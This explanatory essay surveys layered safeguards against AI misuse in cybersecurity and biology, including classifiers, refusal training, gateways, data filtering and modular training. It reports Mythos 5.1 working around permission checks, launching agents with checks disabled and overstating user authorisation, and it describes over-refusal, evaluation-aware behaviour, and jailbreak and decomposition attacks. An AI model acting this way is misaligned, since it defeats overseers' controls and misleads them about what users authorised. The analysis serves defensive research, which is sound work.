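# Layered access controls for dangerous AI capabilities and how each layer fails

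## What is being protected and where a safeguard can sit

AI companies use layered access controls to let some people use a model's most dangerous abilities while denying them to everyone else. Some controls change the model through training, while others apply to the software around it or to the customer's account. Companies combine them because each one fails in known ways.

Claude, a family of AI models developed by Anthropic, is the clearest example. The company's 9 November announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), presents two products that use the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the technical documentation, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the only difference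 is Mythos's more permissive safeguards. Fable therefore has the same underlying capabilities as Mythos, and only its safeguards keep the public from using all of them. Most customers rarely notice these safeguards. In early data on Fable 5, the June 2026 version, Anthropic found that more than 95% of sessions never triggered a switch to a weaker model.

### Why cyberattack and biology

In cybersecurity, the worry is a model that finds flaws in software and writes exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 already did this better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the current version, Mythos 5.2, scores 89.6% on a test of rediscovering catalogued software flaws, up from 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. Security staff want the same skill because they have to find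 flaws before an intruder does. The ability is dual use, meaning it serves both legitimate and harmful ends, so the content of a request alone does not show which end it serves.

Beneficial and dangerous work overlapped in biology long before AI. To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) adds the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure whose developers isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. AI extends this overlap to design work. Mythos-class models outperform specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Anthropic says this skill is promising for gene therapy but could also help in designing dangerous viruses.

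An answer is worth guarding because of its capability gain, meaning how much more it lets a user do than the tools and models already available. A fact found in any textbook provides no capability gain, even if the subject is alarming.

The gain depends on who is asking, and developers worry about actors ranging from novices to governments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable and Mythos 5.1 concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic also judges, with some uncertainty, that the model cannot yet replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Mowshowitz agrees with the same verdict on version 5.2 and quotes results from an exercise behind it. Of 16 participants working on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, but no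 report has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model seems to help a great deal with the labour and much less with the judgement.

Skilled criminals need the model to work faster and more cheaply, and Anthropic expects the money in cyberattacks to motivate them to get around safeguards. States have their own experts. According to the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, which Anthropic cites, several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A capable model could accelerate these. A state can also wait, hire staff and set up a convincing front company, so a safeguard that stops a novice may barely slow it down. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey by the research institute GovAI, concentrates on non-state actors.

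### One request, from account check to later review

A company might hire a security firm to attack its server and find weaknesses before a criminal does. A tester at the firm asks an AI agent, a model connected to tools for running programs and reaching other computers, for a working exploit against that server. Many of the safeguards that apply to this request are in the serving layer, the software a provider runs around a model to filter, reroute, limit, log and review its use.

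The account check comes first. The provider can offer verified access, which gives checked people or organisations a model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* allows exploit development only in a tier that is limited to organisations, and a firm needs further approval before it does security work for clients. Some uses, such as extortion and the mass destruction of data, remain off limits to everyone. Verification lets the provider check facts that a prompt could not establish, such as the firm's business registration and its standing in the trade. But the provider does not learn what the tester will ask for next month, or whether the person using the account is the tester or a thief with a stolen login. It also learns little about the client, because the approval covers each service that the firm offers, while clients and servers change from job to job. Anthropic's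 usage policy allows security testing when the system's owner has authorised it, and forbids bypassing security controls without authorisation. The legitimacy of a request therefore depends on the client's consent, which is recorded in a contract in the client's files.

Next the request reaches an input classifier. A classifier is a smaller automated system that judges whether a request or an answer falls in a restricted category. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the classifiers on Fable 5.2 check everything the model reads, including files, stored memory and web search results, so text that the tester never typed can cause a block. A request to build an exploit is easy to recognise. If the tester is using Fable in one of Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request normally leads to a fallback, which means the system sends it to a less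 capable model instead of the one the user chose, in this case Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the tester of the switch. The classifier can only examine the text it receives, so if the tester attaches the client's letter of permission, it can register that there is a letter but cannot tell whether the client wrote it.

A request that passes goes on to the model. Developers use refusal training to teach models to decline harmful requests, but the underlying ability remains. The model has a fuller view of the task than any other point on the route because it works through the whole conversation and plans the steps. It might notice that the server's address belongs to a hospital that the tester never mentioned. But most of its information about the tester comes from the tester, and a confident lie is hard to distinguish from the truth. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims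 of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. Users can also attempt a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Many jailbreaks unlock one narrow behaviour, but developers most fear a universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of restricted tasks.

An output classifier checks the answer as the model produces it and can stop it partway. Because it examines the answer itself, a vague or disguised question is less effective at hiding the request when the answer is plainly an attack program. But code for a paid security test can be identical to code for a criminal break-in, and the classifier has no information about where the code will be used.

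Up to this point the agent has only written an exploit. To use it, the agent must send traffic to the server, and a gateway can block that traffic. A gateway is software outside the model that must approve an agent's action before it takes effect. It checks specific details, such as the command and the network address, so if the client has supplied a list of the machines that the test may touch, the gateway can reject every other target. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes related measures, including limits on an agent's network access and human approval before it runs code. It is important that the gateway is separate from the model, because a model may work around checks. In fewer than 0.01% of the internal uses that it monitored, Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1 working around classifiers or faulty permission checks, or starting other agents with the checks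 switched off, to finish the user's task. Even a well-separated gateway cannot block code that the tester copies into another window and runs by hand.

Later review happens hours or weeks after the exchange. Anthropic keeps Fable traffic for 30 days by default, with exceptions for some business customers. These records help analysts find attacks that span many requests, which a check on any single request would miss. According to the Frontier Model Forum, human reviewers may handle ambiguous cases better than software does. But they are slow, and customers may object to strangers reading their conversations. If the tester turns out to be an impostor, the provider can close the account and improve its classifiers, but the impostor already has the exploit.

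### Two kinds of error

A safeguard can fail by letting a harmful request through or by blocking a harmless one (a false positive). Better engineering reduces both errors, but a safeguard that uses only the text of a request cannot eliminate them, because some requests are dual use. If a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner send the same words, the safeguard must treat them alike, and it will be wrong about one of them.

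*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a user asking which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Students and vaccine developers have good reason to ask this, but someone using decomposition, which means splitting a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, might ask it too. Systems can try to infer the user's purpose from the rest of the conversation, but Wybitul points out that the user also writes that context and can make it up. Unlike a jailbreak, this failure does not involve tricking the safeguard into misinterpreting the question, so making the safeguard harder to trick would not help.

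If one in a thousand people who send a given text means harm, a provider that blocks the text turns away 999 legitimate users for every attacker it stops. Blocking is the better policy when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, where p is the share of senders who mean harm, H is the additional harm one of them would do with the answer, and C is the harm done by turning away one legitimate user. At one in a thousand, H has to be more than 999 times C. It could easily be that large for help with a pandemic weapon, but it will not be for an answer that adds little capability. Nobody knows p or H precisely, which is a large part of why reasonable people disagree about what to block.

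Developers lean towards blocking where the possible harm is extreme. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into benign, ambiguous (such as finding vulnerabilities) and harmful (such as building a chain of exploits), and sets its classifiers to block the last two groups. As a safety margin, it also blocks some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. The company made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. It began by blocking almost all biology requests.

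An update in August 2026 cut the biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, but false positives will probably remain a problem for professionals. The gains came on questions such as how to interpret a lab result, whose wording distinguishes them from weapons work. Virology, toxicology and molecular design, where wording is less help in making that distinction, stayed blocked. Anthropic said that it would open those areas through trusted access, which depends on who is asking.

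### Information and action

As code on a screen, the tester's exploit is dangerous information, which does its harm once the wrong person has read it. When the agent launches it at the server, it becomes a dangerous action, which a gateway can stop before it takes effect. The Frontier Model Forum argues that restrictions on an agent's surroundings can limit the damage even if other safeguards fail. That is right for actions the agent itself takes, but not for an answer that a person reads and uses elsewhere.

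In biology, the thing to protect is mostly information. The laboratory work usually happens outside the provider's systems, so the output classifier is the provider's last chance to prevent harm. Cybersecurity involves both information and actions. A gateway adds protection beyond the classifier there, but only against people who need the agent to carry out the attack, since someone who can run the exploit unaided needs only the code. The two fields also differ in how long a leak stays dangerous. The exploit against the client's server is useless once the client repairs the flaw, whereas a method for making a pathogen may remain useful for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

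### Where the positions part

Supporters of refusal training want the model to make the judgement because it has the fullest view of the task. Others would leave the dangerous capability out of the public model, so that there is nothing for a jailbreak to unlock. A third approach relies on filtering and monitoring in the serving layer, which a company can revise without retraining its main model. Wybitul and other advocates of verified access think the missing fact is who the user is. Provenance-based authorization goes beyond identity, allowing a request only if a checkable record shows who is behind it, on whose authority and within what limits. For an agent, the record would be a delegation chain, a series of signed records showing how authority passed from a person or organisation to the agent. In the tester's case, it could include the client's consent. Most developers combine several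 of these measures, so the disputes are largely about how much weight to give each and in what order to apply them. One dispute is whether the model or separate software should have the final say. Another is whether several layers protect much better than one, since a single cause could defeat several at once, which is called a shared failure. People also disagree about how much one bypass matters. That question took on practical importance in June 2026, when the US government's response to a single report led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 for more than two weeks.

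## The case for teaching the model to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. This stage does not teach it to refuse, so if a prompt opens like a bomb-making manual, the model continues the manual. Developers add refusals in later training, usually by combining several methods.

### How refusal training works

The simplest way to teach refusal is by imitation. Developers write example conversations that refuse harmful requests and fully answer harmless ones. They then fine-tune the model, which means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the example replies more probable. This teaches a pattern quickly, but because the examples contain only good replies, the model learns little about which of two bad replies is worse.

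Reinforcement learning from human feedback adds a comparison between replies. The model writes two replies to the same request and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts them by giving each reply a score r. In the standard version, the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so equal scores mean even odds and a lead of two points means about 88%. Developers then train the main model to write high-scoring replies, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. A flat "no" can score below a reply that declines the dangerous part and helps with the rest, so the method can teach the model to refuse only part of a request. However, the score only approximates what people want. The Frontier Model Forum warns that models can exploit the difference, for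 example by padding a reply with words that score well and add nothing.

Human judgements are slow to collect, and even a large set of them leaves the underlying rule implicit. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, starts from written principles. The model drafts a reply, criticises it against one of the principles and revises it, and developers fine-tune the model on the revisions. An AI judge then compares pairs of replies against the principles, supplying preferences that people would otherwise provide. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from 2024, also teaches the model the rules themselves. In its training examples, the model reasons through the relevant part of the safety policy before replying. A judge model with access to the policy then scores further attempts. Developers hope the model can then apply the policy to cases that the examples didn't cover.

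Developers also use adversarial training. People and automated attackers search for jailbreaks, and developers add the successful ones to the training data with the replies the model should have given. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a baseline defence that may still miss novel attacks.

Teaching a model to refuse leaves its abilities in place. Anthropic's developers can see those abilities in "helpful-only" versions of their models, which have no safeguards. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range of one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation when tested on simulated influence campaigns. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people.

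### Why let the model decide

Refusal training lets the model, the part of the system best able to understand a request, decide whether to answer it. The classifiers around a model have to be fast, so they are often less capable than the model, and Wybitul notes that attackers can exploit this difference. A model that judges requests itself avoids this problem because, in principle, if it understands a disguised request well enough to answer it, it can also recognise what the request is for.

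The model can also help with only part of a request. In one of Anthropic's tests, a simulated user gradually revealed that a social-media campaign was deceptive. Mythos 5.1 helped with the legitimate messaging but declined to produce the posting schedule and fake account histories that would have made the accounts look independent. A safeguard that could only allow or block the whole conversation would have either blocked the legitimate work or allowed the deception. The model can ask questions, too. Anthropic found in June 2026 tests that Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, raised concerns earlier than its predecessor, for instance by asking what a requested item was for before starting work.

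A model can be taught to refuse without knowing who the user is. Even Wybitul, who favours verification, accepts that linking real identities to requests creates risks of surveillance and leaks. Someone with a question about drugs or an eating disorder may reasonably not want to show a passport first.

Another advantage is that the refusal behavior is in the model's weights, so it still operates when a different company serves the model or when the provider's filters are off. Developers can measure how well it works.

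### Refusal rates in 2026

Anthropic tested Fable 5.1, the September 2026 version that preceded the current one, without its production classifiers and monitoring. Each test prompt was a single message, either a clear violation of the usage policy or a harmless question on a sensitive subject. The prompts covered 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic first ran them through the API, the interface for software developers, with no further instructions. It then ran them with the system prompt, the instructions that its consumer app, claude.ai, places before every conversation. The table converts Anthropic's results into error rates.

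| Model | Harmful requests the model helped with: API | Same, on claude.ai | Harmless requests it refused: API | Same, on claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.91% | not offered | 0.03% | not offered |

On the API, Fable 5.1 helped with 5.33% of harmful requests, nearly twice the rate of Mythos 5. Most of its gap with Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs, where it tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details. In one case it declined to give a dose for an injection but described how to make the injection safer. Anthropic's graders deliberately counted many such replies as failures, even when the replies discouraged drug use. A public health worker might count some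 of them as successes, so part of the 5.33% reflects a disagreement about policy. Anthropic had already noted this tendency in July, when it described Opus 5's replies in harm-reduction conversations as longer and more detailed than is desirable.

The claude.ai column suggests that refusals depend on the system prompt as well as the model. Adding a system prompt removed more than nine-tenths of Fable 5.1's failures, though it also led to a few more refusals of harmless questions. A business that builds on the API without similar instructions gets a model that fails more often, unless another safeguard compensates.

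These figures also leave out the hardest cases. The prompts were clearly harmful or clearly harmless, so a low error rate on both sets is little evidence of how the model would handle a request that could come from either a vaccine researcher or a poisoner. The model also has little opportunity to go wrong in a single message. In Anthropic's tests on child safety, Fable 5.1 handled 99.9% of single harmful messages safely through the API, but it behaved appropriately throughout only 84% of longer conversations, in which another Claude model played a user with a persona and a plan. The two rates are not directly comparable, because one poor reply is enough to fail a whole conversation. With the claude.ai prompt, the rate for longer conversations rose to 100%.

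A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), quotes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed that model's internal representations of being evaluated, and its cooperation with misuse increased modestly. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the effect is not distorting the results much, but implies that this could change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a related warning that a lack of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

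### Users can invent the context

The model judges a request by its context, most of which the user writes. Anthropic's reviewers found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more susceptible than Mythos 5 to framings that could make a harmful request look legitimate. For example, it was slightly more willing to voice an extremist persona when the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. In some long conversations about child safety, it accepted that the user had an academic or protective purpose and gave specific detail about how abusers groom children. Anthropic argues that protective literature already contains that level of detail, so the replies would give an abuser no meaningful help. That may well be right about those replies, but the model still had no way to check the user's purpose.

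Better training can make the model more sceptical of claims of authority, but a model that rejects every such claim will also refuse a penetration tester who has a signed contract. Exaggerated claims can also come from the model itself. When Mythos 5.1 worked around checks during Anthropic's internal use, it sometimes did so by overstating what the user had authorised.

Defenders of refusal training have two good replies. First, asking users about their purpose makes lying harder, because an impostor has to keep a story consistent through a long technical conversation. Second, for many requests the model can give the part of the answer that would be safe for anyone to have, without settling who is asking. Developers can also train a model to prioritize the provider's instructions over the user's claims. Wybitul considers going further by building verified facts about the user into safety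 training. He thinks this is possible in theory but expects the result to be more opaque and less modular than a separate system that checks credentials.

### Jailbreaks and long conversations

A jailbreak works because safety training covers a finite set of situations and the ability remains available outside them. The model has to generalise from its training examples, and an attacker can keep looking for wording or circumstances in which it generalises badly. The Frontier Model Forum describes current safety training as modifying surface-level behaviour. It also says the field has no reliable way to assess how effective this training is, which makes it hard to predict how well the methods will work on stronger models.

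Long conversations can also weaken a model's refusals, even though seeing the whole conversation is supposed to be its great advantage. Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before it had established the user's intent, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. Through the API, it performed worse than Mythos 5 in long conversations about surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. The reviewers add that these lapses were not pervasive and that the model kept declining the most dangerous practical steps.

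The best evidence that training can make models better at refusing comes from OpenAI. On its own set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5% in one generation of models, which OpenAI attributes to new training techniques for robustness.

An average refusal rate is a poor measure of protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915^20). Real attempts are not independent. Some requests may fail however often the attacker repeats them, while an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than this calculation predicts.

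Outside testers have had much less success against the finished product. Gray Swan, a security company, ran an automated attacker against Anthropic's Fable 5.1 with 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. Another contractor, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts about cyberattacks without obtaining anything an attacker could turn into a weapon. But both tested refusals and classifiers together, so the results do not show how much the refusals contributed.

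### Decomposition hides the aim

Decomposition breaks a harmful task into questions that the model should answer individually. Spreading those questions across separate conversations also removes the model's main advantage, which is having the whole task in context.

Trajectory Labs, a testing company under contract to Anthropic, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on Fable 5.1 with all its safeguards running. Each task was to reproduce an exploit for a publicly documented flaw. The testers never got a complete working exploit from Fable alone, and they found no universal jailbreak. They reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic decided that one was permitted work, since the model had found a flaw and repaired it. In the other ten, the testers had divided the task into requests that each looked defensive or educational and didn't reveal the target or the overall objective. When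 a request did state the objective, the safeguards blocked it.

Six of those ten sessions produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers eventually got one, but only after a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic points out that each success took a lot of manual work and applied only to its own task. It also expects that weaker models could produce comparable results unaided, which would mean Fable added little capability. This is a fair defence, but the claim about weaker models is a prediction. Running the weaker model alone on the same four tasks would test it.

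Someone who can divide an attack into harmless-looking pieces and then reassemble them already understands a good deal about the attack, so decomposition should help a skilled person more than a novice. Refusal training may therefore hold up reasonably well against novices. It is much harder to see how it could stop experts, because a model that refused every possible component of an exploit would be useless for ordinary programming. Developers can look for patterns across conversations, but that requires records outside the model.

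### Caution spills over

Training a model not to give harmful answers can teach it to avoid the subject altogether. Harmful and harmless questions about poisons use mostly the same words, and if the training data does not separate them carefully, refusing becomes the safe choice for both. The Frontier Model Forum observes that attempts to correct weaknesses can make models refuse legitimate requests, such as medical questions.

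In cybersecurity tests on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refused more legitimate ones.

Despite this tradeoff, a model can improve on both kinds of error at once. In the table, Fable 5 made fewer of both than Sonnet 5, on the API and on claude.ai. OpenAI likewise reports that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. Its test prompts came from real use and from people trying to make the model misbehave, and the gains extended to severe cases in which the danger came from the wider context. Partial answers probably help explain this, since a model that can leave out the dangerous detail has less reason to reject the entire question.

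Measured over-refusal can also come from classifiers rather than refusal training. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (DeepLearning.AI, 2026) reports that Vals AI, a company that runs AI benchmarks, found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, found that it refused about 35% of tasks. Without its classifiers, the trained model refused only 0.01% of the harmless questions in Anthropic's own test. The question sets differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable. But the benchmark figures include the effect of classifiers that flagged science questions and switched the task to Opus 4.8, so they should not be blamed on refusal training. If anything, the contrast favours letting the model judge, because it can discuss a sensitive subject without treating every question about it as an attack.

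### Further training can remove the refusals

A model trained to refuse keeps its refusals when another provider hosts it, but it may lose them if someone changes its weights. The Frontier Model Forum cites earlier research in which further training on harmful examples rapidly undid safety training, sometimes with only dozens of examples. Refusal training leaves the dangerous ability in the model, which is also why jailbreaks are possible. The new training only has to change when the model uses that ability, and developers taught it to refuse through the same kind of adjustment.

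A user who can only send prompts to a model on the provider's computers can't retrain it to stop refusing, but someone who has the weights can, whether the company published them or a thief stole them. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model without handing over the weights. These providers can screen the customers, check the training data for harmful material, and compare the model's behaviour before and after. None of those checks applies once somebody else has the weights. Removing the dangerous knowledge itself would leave less to recover, although the Frontier Model Forum warns that small amounts of further training may reverse some attempts at that too.

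### Where refusal still earns its place

Refusal training is most useful where many people ask for harmful things, few of them persist, and no single answer is catastrophic, as with drug misuse and disordered eating. Preventing 95% of harmful answers in these areas is worth a great deal even if the other 5% get through, and requiring everyone to prove their identity first would be excessive. Refusal training also covers an unusually wide range of harms. Anthropic measures it across all 16 policy areas, whereas Fable's special classifiers concentrate on biology and cybersecurity.

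For help with a pandemic weapon, the same percentages are nowhere near good enough. A determined person needs only one route that works, and tests of the model alone give no grounds for confidence that they won't find one. Refusal can still stop a careless or inexperienced attacker, and it slows a skilled one. Those gains are worthwhile, but they do not justify offering the most dangerous abilities to the public with refusal as the only barrier. If the weights might leak, there is a stronger case for asking whether the public model should have those abilities at all.

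## The case for leaving the capability out of the public model

If the public model never acquired a dangerous ability, jailbreaks and malicious fine-tuning would elicit much less, and the provider could relax the filters that now block harmless questions. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) argues on these grounds that limiting what a model can do gives stronger assurance against misuse than steering its behaviour or classifying its outputs.

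### Filtering the training data

Data filtering removes documents on a dangerous subject before training starts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage filter. A keyword search cleared more than 90% of documents, and a small classifier read the rest, using less than 1% of the computing power of training. The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered text. On questions related to biological weapons, asked without answer choices, the filtered models did about as well as guessing, with no measurable loss of general ability.

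A more selective filter at Anthropic achieved less. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering lowered a model's score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The model showed no significant loss on general knowledge, code or prose. When the team filtered more aggressively, performance fell mainly in ordinary chemistry and biology.

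Removing individual tokens (words or pieces of words) from the training data seems to work better than removing whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models knew less about medicine, but they learned to decline medical questions better than the unfiltered model did.

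Developers have to filter training data before the most expensive stage of development, so correcting a mistake can mean training the model again. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments of this kind as expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback. Filtering also leaves the same gaps in the model for every user, including a vaccine laboratory that needs the missing knowledge.

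### How long the ignorance lasts

O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The models resisted more than ten times as much of this retraining as earlier safeguards could. But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing power for one such attack costs about $50, if the attacker already has suitable text.

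Maiwald and colleagues filtered viral proteins out of the training data for models that learn from protein sequences instead of prose. This made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and hardly affected their performance on other tasks. In the largest model, though, most of the loss in predicting the effects of viral mutations was on retroviruses, while performance on some other viral families barely changed. Restoring what the filter had removed cost at most about $80, even for that model.

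Another experiment makes filtering look even weaker. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) found that a filtered model with a billion parameters caught up with an unfiltered one at predicting medical text after fine-tuning on only 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel. O'Brien and colleagues used three thousand times as much text. The real gap is probably smaller than these numbers suggest, because the two tests measure different things. O'Brien and colleagues asked their model for facts, whereas a model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by learning how they are written.

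All these attacks involve retraining, which prompts alone cannot do, so filtering protects a hosted model better than the prices imply.

### Unlearning after training

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. One common method trains the model so that dangerous text produces a random pattern of internal activity while other text produces the usual pattern. Unlearning is far cheaper than training a new model, and a developer can do it after discovering a problem, but it tends to suppress knowledge without erasing it. O'Brien and colleagues tested a related technique, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of harmful material. Its protection quickly wore off when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text with no dangerous content.

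The timing of unlearning appears to matter a great deal. When Glarou and Jaggi applied unlearning to their filtered billion-parameter model, an attacker needed about 1.5 times as much text to undo the protection. They then tried suppressing the subject throughout training by adding, after every 50 ordinary steps, one step that made the model worse at predicting the removed medical documents. This raised the attacker's requirement twentyfold, with little loss of general ability but some loss of ability in biology. The requirement was still small, at about two million tokens, but the advantage grew with each increase in model size.

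### Separate models for separate users

A developer could give the public a model without advanced virology and give vetted laboratories a model that has it. The simplest way is to train each version from scratch on its own filtered data, but four restricted subjects allow 16 combinations, and each would need its own training run. Branching requires less training because the developer trains one filtered model, copies it, and fine-tunes each copy on the restricted material its users are allowed to access. The provider must still keep every copy running, including those that few people use.

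The copies can share most of their weights if each restricted subject goes into a small add-on. This is usually a LoRA adapter, a set of extra weights that the developer trains while leaving the main model unchanged. Adapters may be too small to hold everything a model would learn about a large subject during its original training.

### How GRAM works

Gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM, are an attempt to produce all 16 versions from a single training run. AE Studio, a research company, developed the method with Anthropic and published it in July 2026. It builds on *Gradient Routing* (2024), whose lead author, Alex Cloud, also worked on GRAM. During training, a gradient indicates how each weight should change to improve the model's predictions. For each kind of data, gradient routing applies those changes only to the weights the developer has chosen.

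A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each containing a large block of artificial neurons. GRAM keeps this block as the core and adds several much smaller blocks, the modules, one for each restricted subject. The output of the combined blocks is

h_out = E_core(h_in) + Σ m_i × E_i(h_in)

Here h_in is the input to the blocks, E_core is the core's computation, and E_i is module i's. The switch m_i is 1 when module i is on and 0 when it is off.

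When the model trains on general text, the core learns as usual. Sometimes training also switches on a random module, so that the core will work well whichever modules are present later. When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module make predictions together, and the virology module always learns from the result. The other modules stay off and learn nothing.

In the main experiment of Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the general weights also learned from restricted text about half the time, although the paper describes them as frozen while the model learns virology. Freezing them more often isolates the subject better, but the model then learns it less well.

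After training, the provider can leave the virology module on for a laboratory that has passed its checks and switch it off for everyone else. A company that publishes its weights could delete the module first.

### What the experiments found

Roland and colleagues measured performance with a compute ratio, which compares a model with an ordinary one trained on everything. A ratio of 1 means the two perform equally well, and 0.5 means the model does as well as the ordinary one did halfway through training.

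The first test of GRAM used a very small model and two million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. On the topics it was meant to keep, GRAM scored 0.95, against 0.96 for separately trained models. With one module off, it scored 0.61 on stories about deadlines, and a model that had never seen such stories scored 0.65. Both ratios are fairly high because a story about a deadline is mostly ordinary language.

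The second experiment used a model with 800 million parameters. It trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Switching off a module removed knowledge of its subject about as well as leaving that subject's data out of training, and general performance stayed close to that of the ordinary model. Training five separate models took five times as much computing power. LoRA adapters did about as well as GRAM when only one was on but got worse when several were on, whereas GRAM's modules could all run together without loss.

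GRAM did better than filtering when labels were missing. The team removed half of the labels and let the model train on the unlabelled text with every module on. GRAM then scored 0.60 on the restricted subjects with the relevant modules switched off, compared with 0.85 for filtering. The likely reason is that a module which already specialises in a subject absorbs most of what the model learns from similar text. This could matter a great deal, because nobody can label a web-sized collection perfectly. But the team removed labels at random, and real labelling mistakes probably cluster around the documents that are hardest to classify.

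The team trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As size increased, models without a restricted subject fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on that subject, and GRAM kept pace with filtering. This trend is encouraging, although each of the two largest sizes had only one run. However, Roland and colleagues note in their summary that larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. That matters because someone seeking a weapon benefits from whatever the model can do, even if an unrestricted model could do more.

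To test whether an attacker could restore the missing knowledge, the team fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from the removed subject. GRAM withstood this about as well as filtering did, while a model that had undergone unlearning recovered most of what it had lost. The researchers call this a limited adversary and expect partial recovery with more data or computing power. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering with about 600 times as much text, and GRAM has not yet been tested at that scale.

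Anyone who steals the complete GRAM model also gets the restricted modules, and switching one back on fully restores the model's capability in that subject. A provider worried about theft would have to store the modules apart from the public model and guard them more closely.

### Missing knowledge can arrive in the prompt

A model trained without data on a subject can still use information about it supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions, and their filtered models did well on them when given a research abstract containing each answer. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstracts, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. An agent that searches the web can find such text without the user's help.

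O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same search tool directly, so the model would add little. This is convincing for a single fact in a published paper, but less so when the model reads fifty papers and works out which of their methods fit together, because that work is itself a capability gain.

In the online discussion of Roland and colleagues' work, a defender of GRAM also argues that feeding a model millions of tokens of virology costs more than using one that already knows the subject, and that the provider can watch for such material in the prompt. Both points are sound for a hosted model, but monitoring prompts depends on a classifier, one of the layers that removing the capability was supposed to make less necessary. The provider cannot monitor prompts if the model's weights are published and people run it themselves.

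O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could make use of the same weakness by keeping dual-use material in a separate database and connecting the model to it only for trusted users. The provider would not need to train a second model and could update the database at any time.

### Can hacking be separated from programming?

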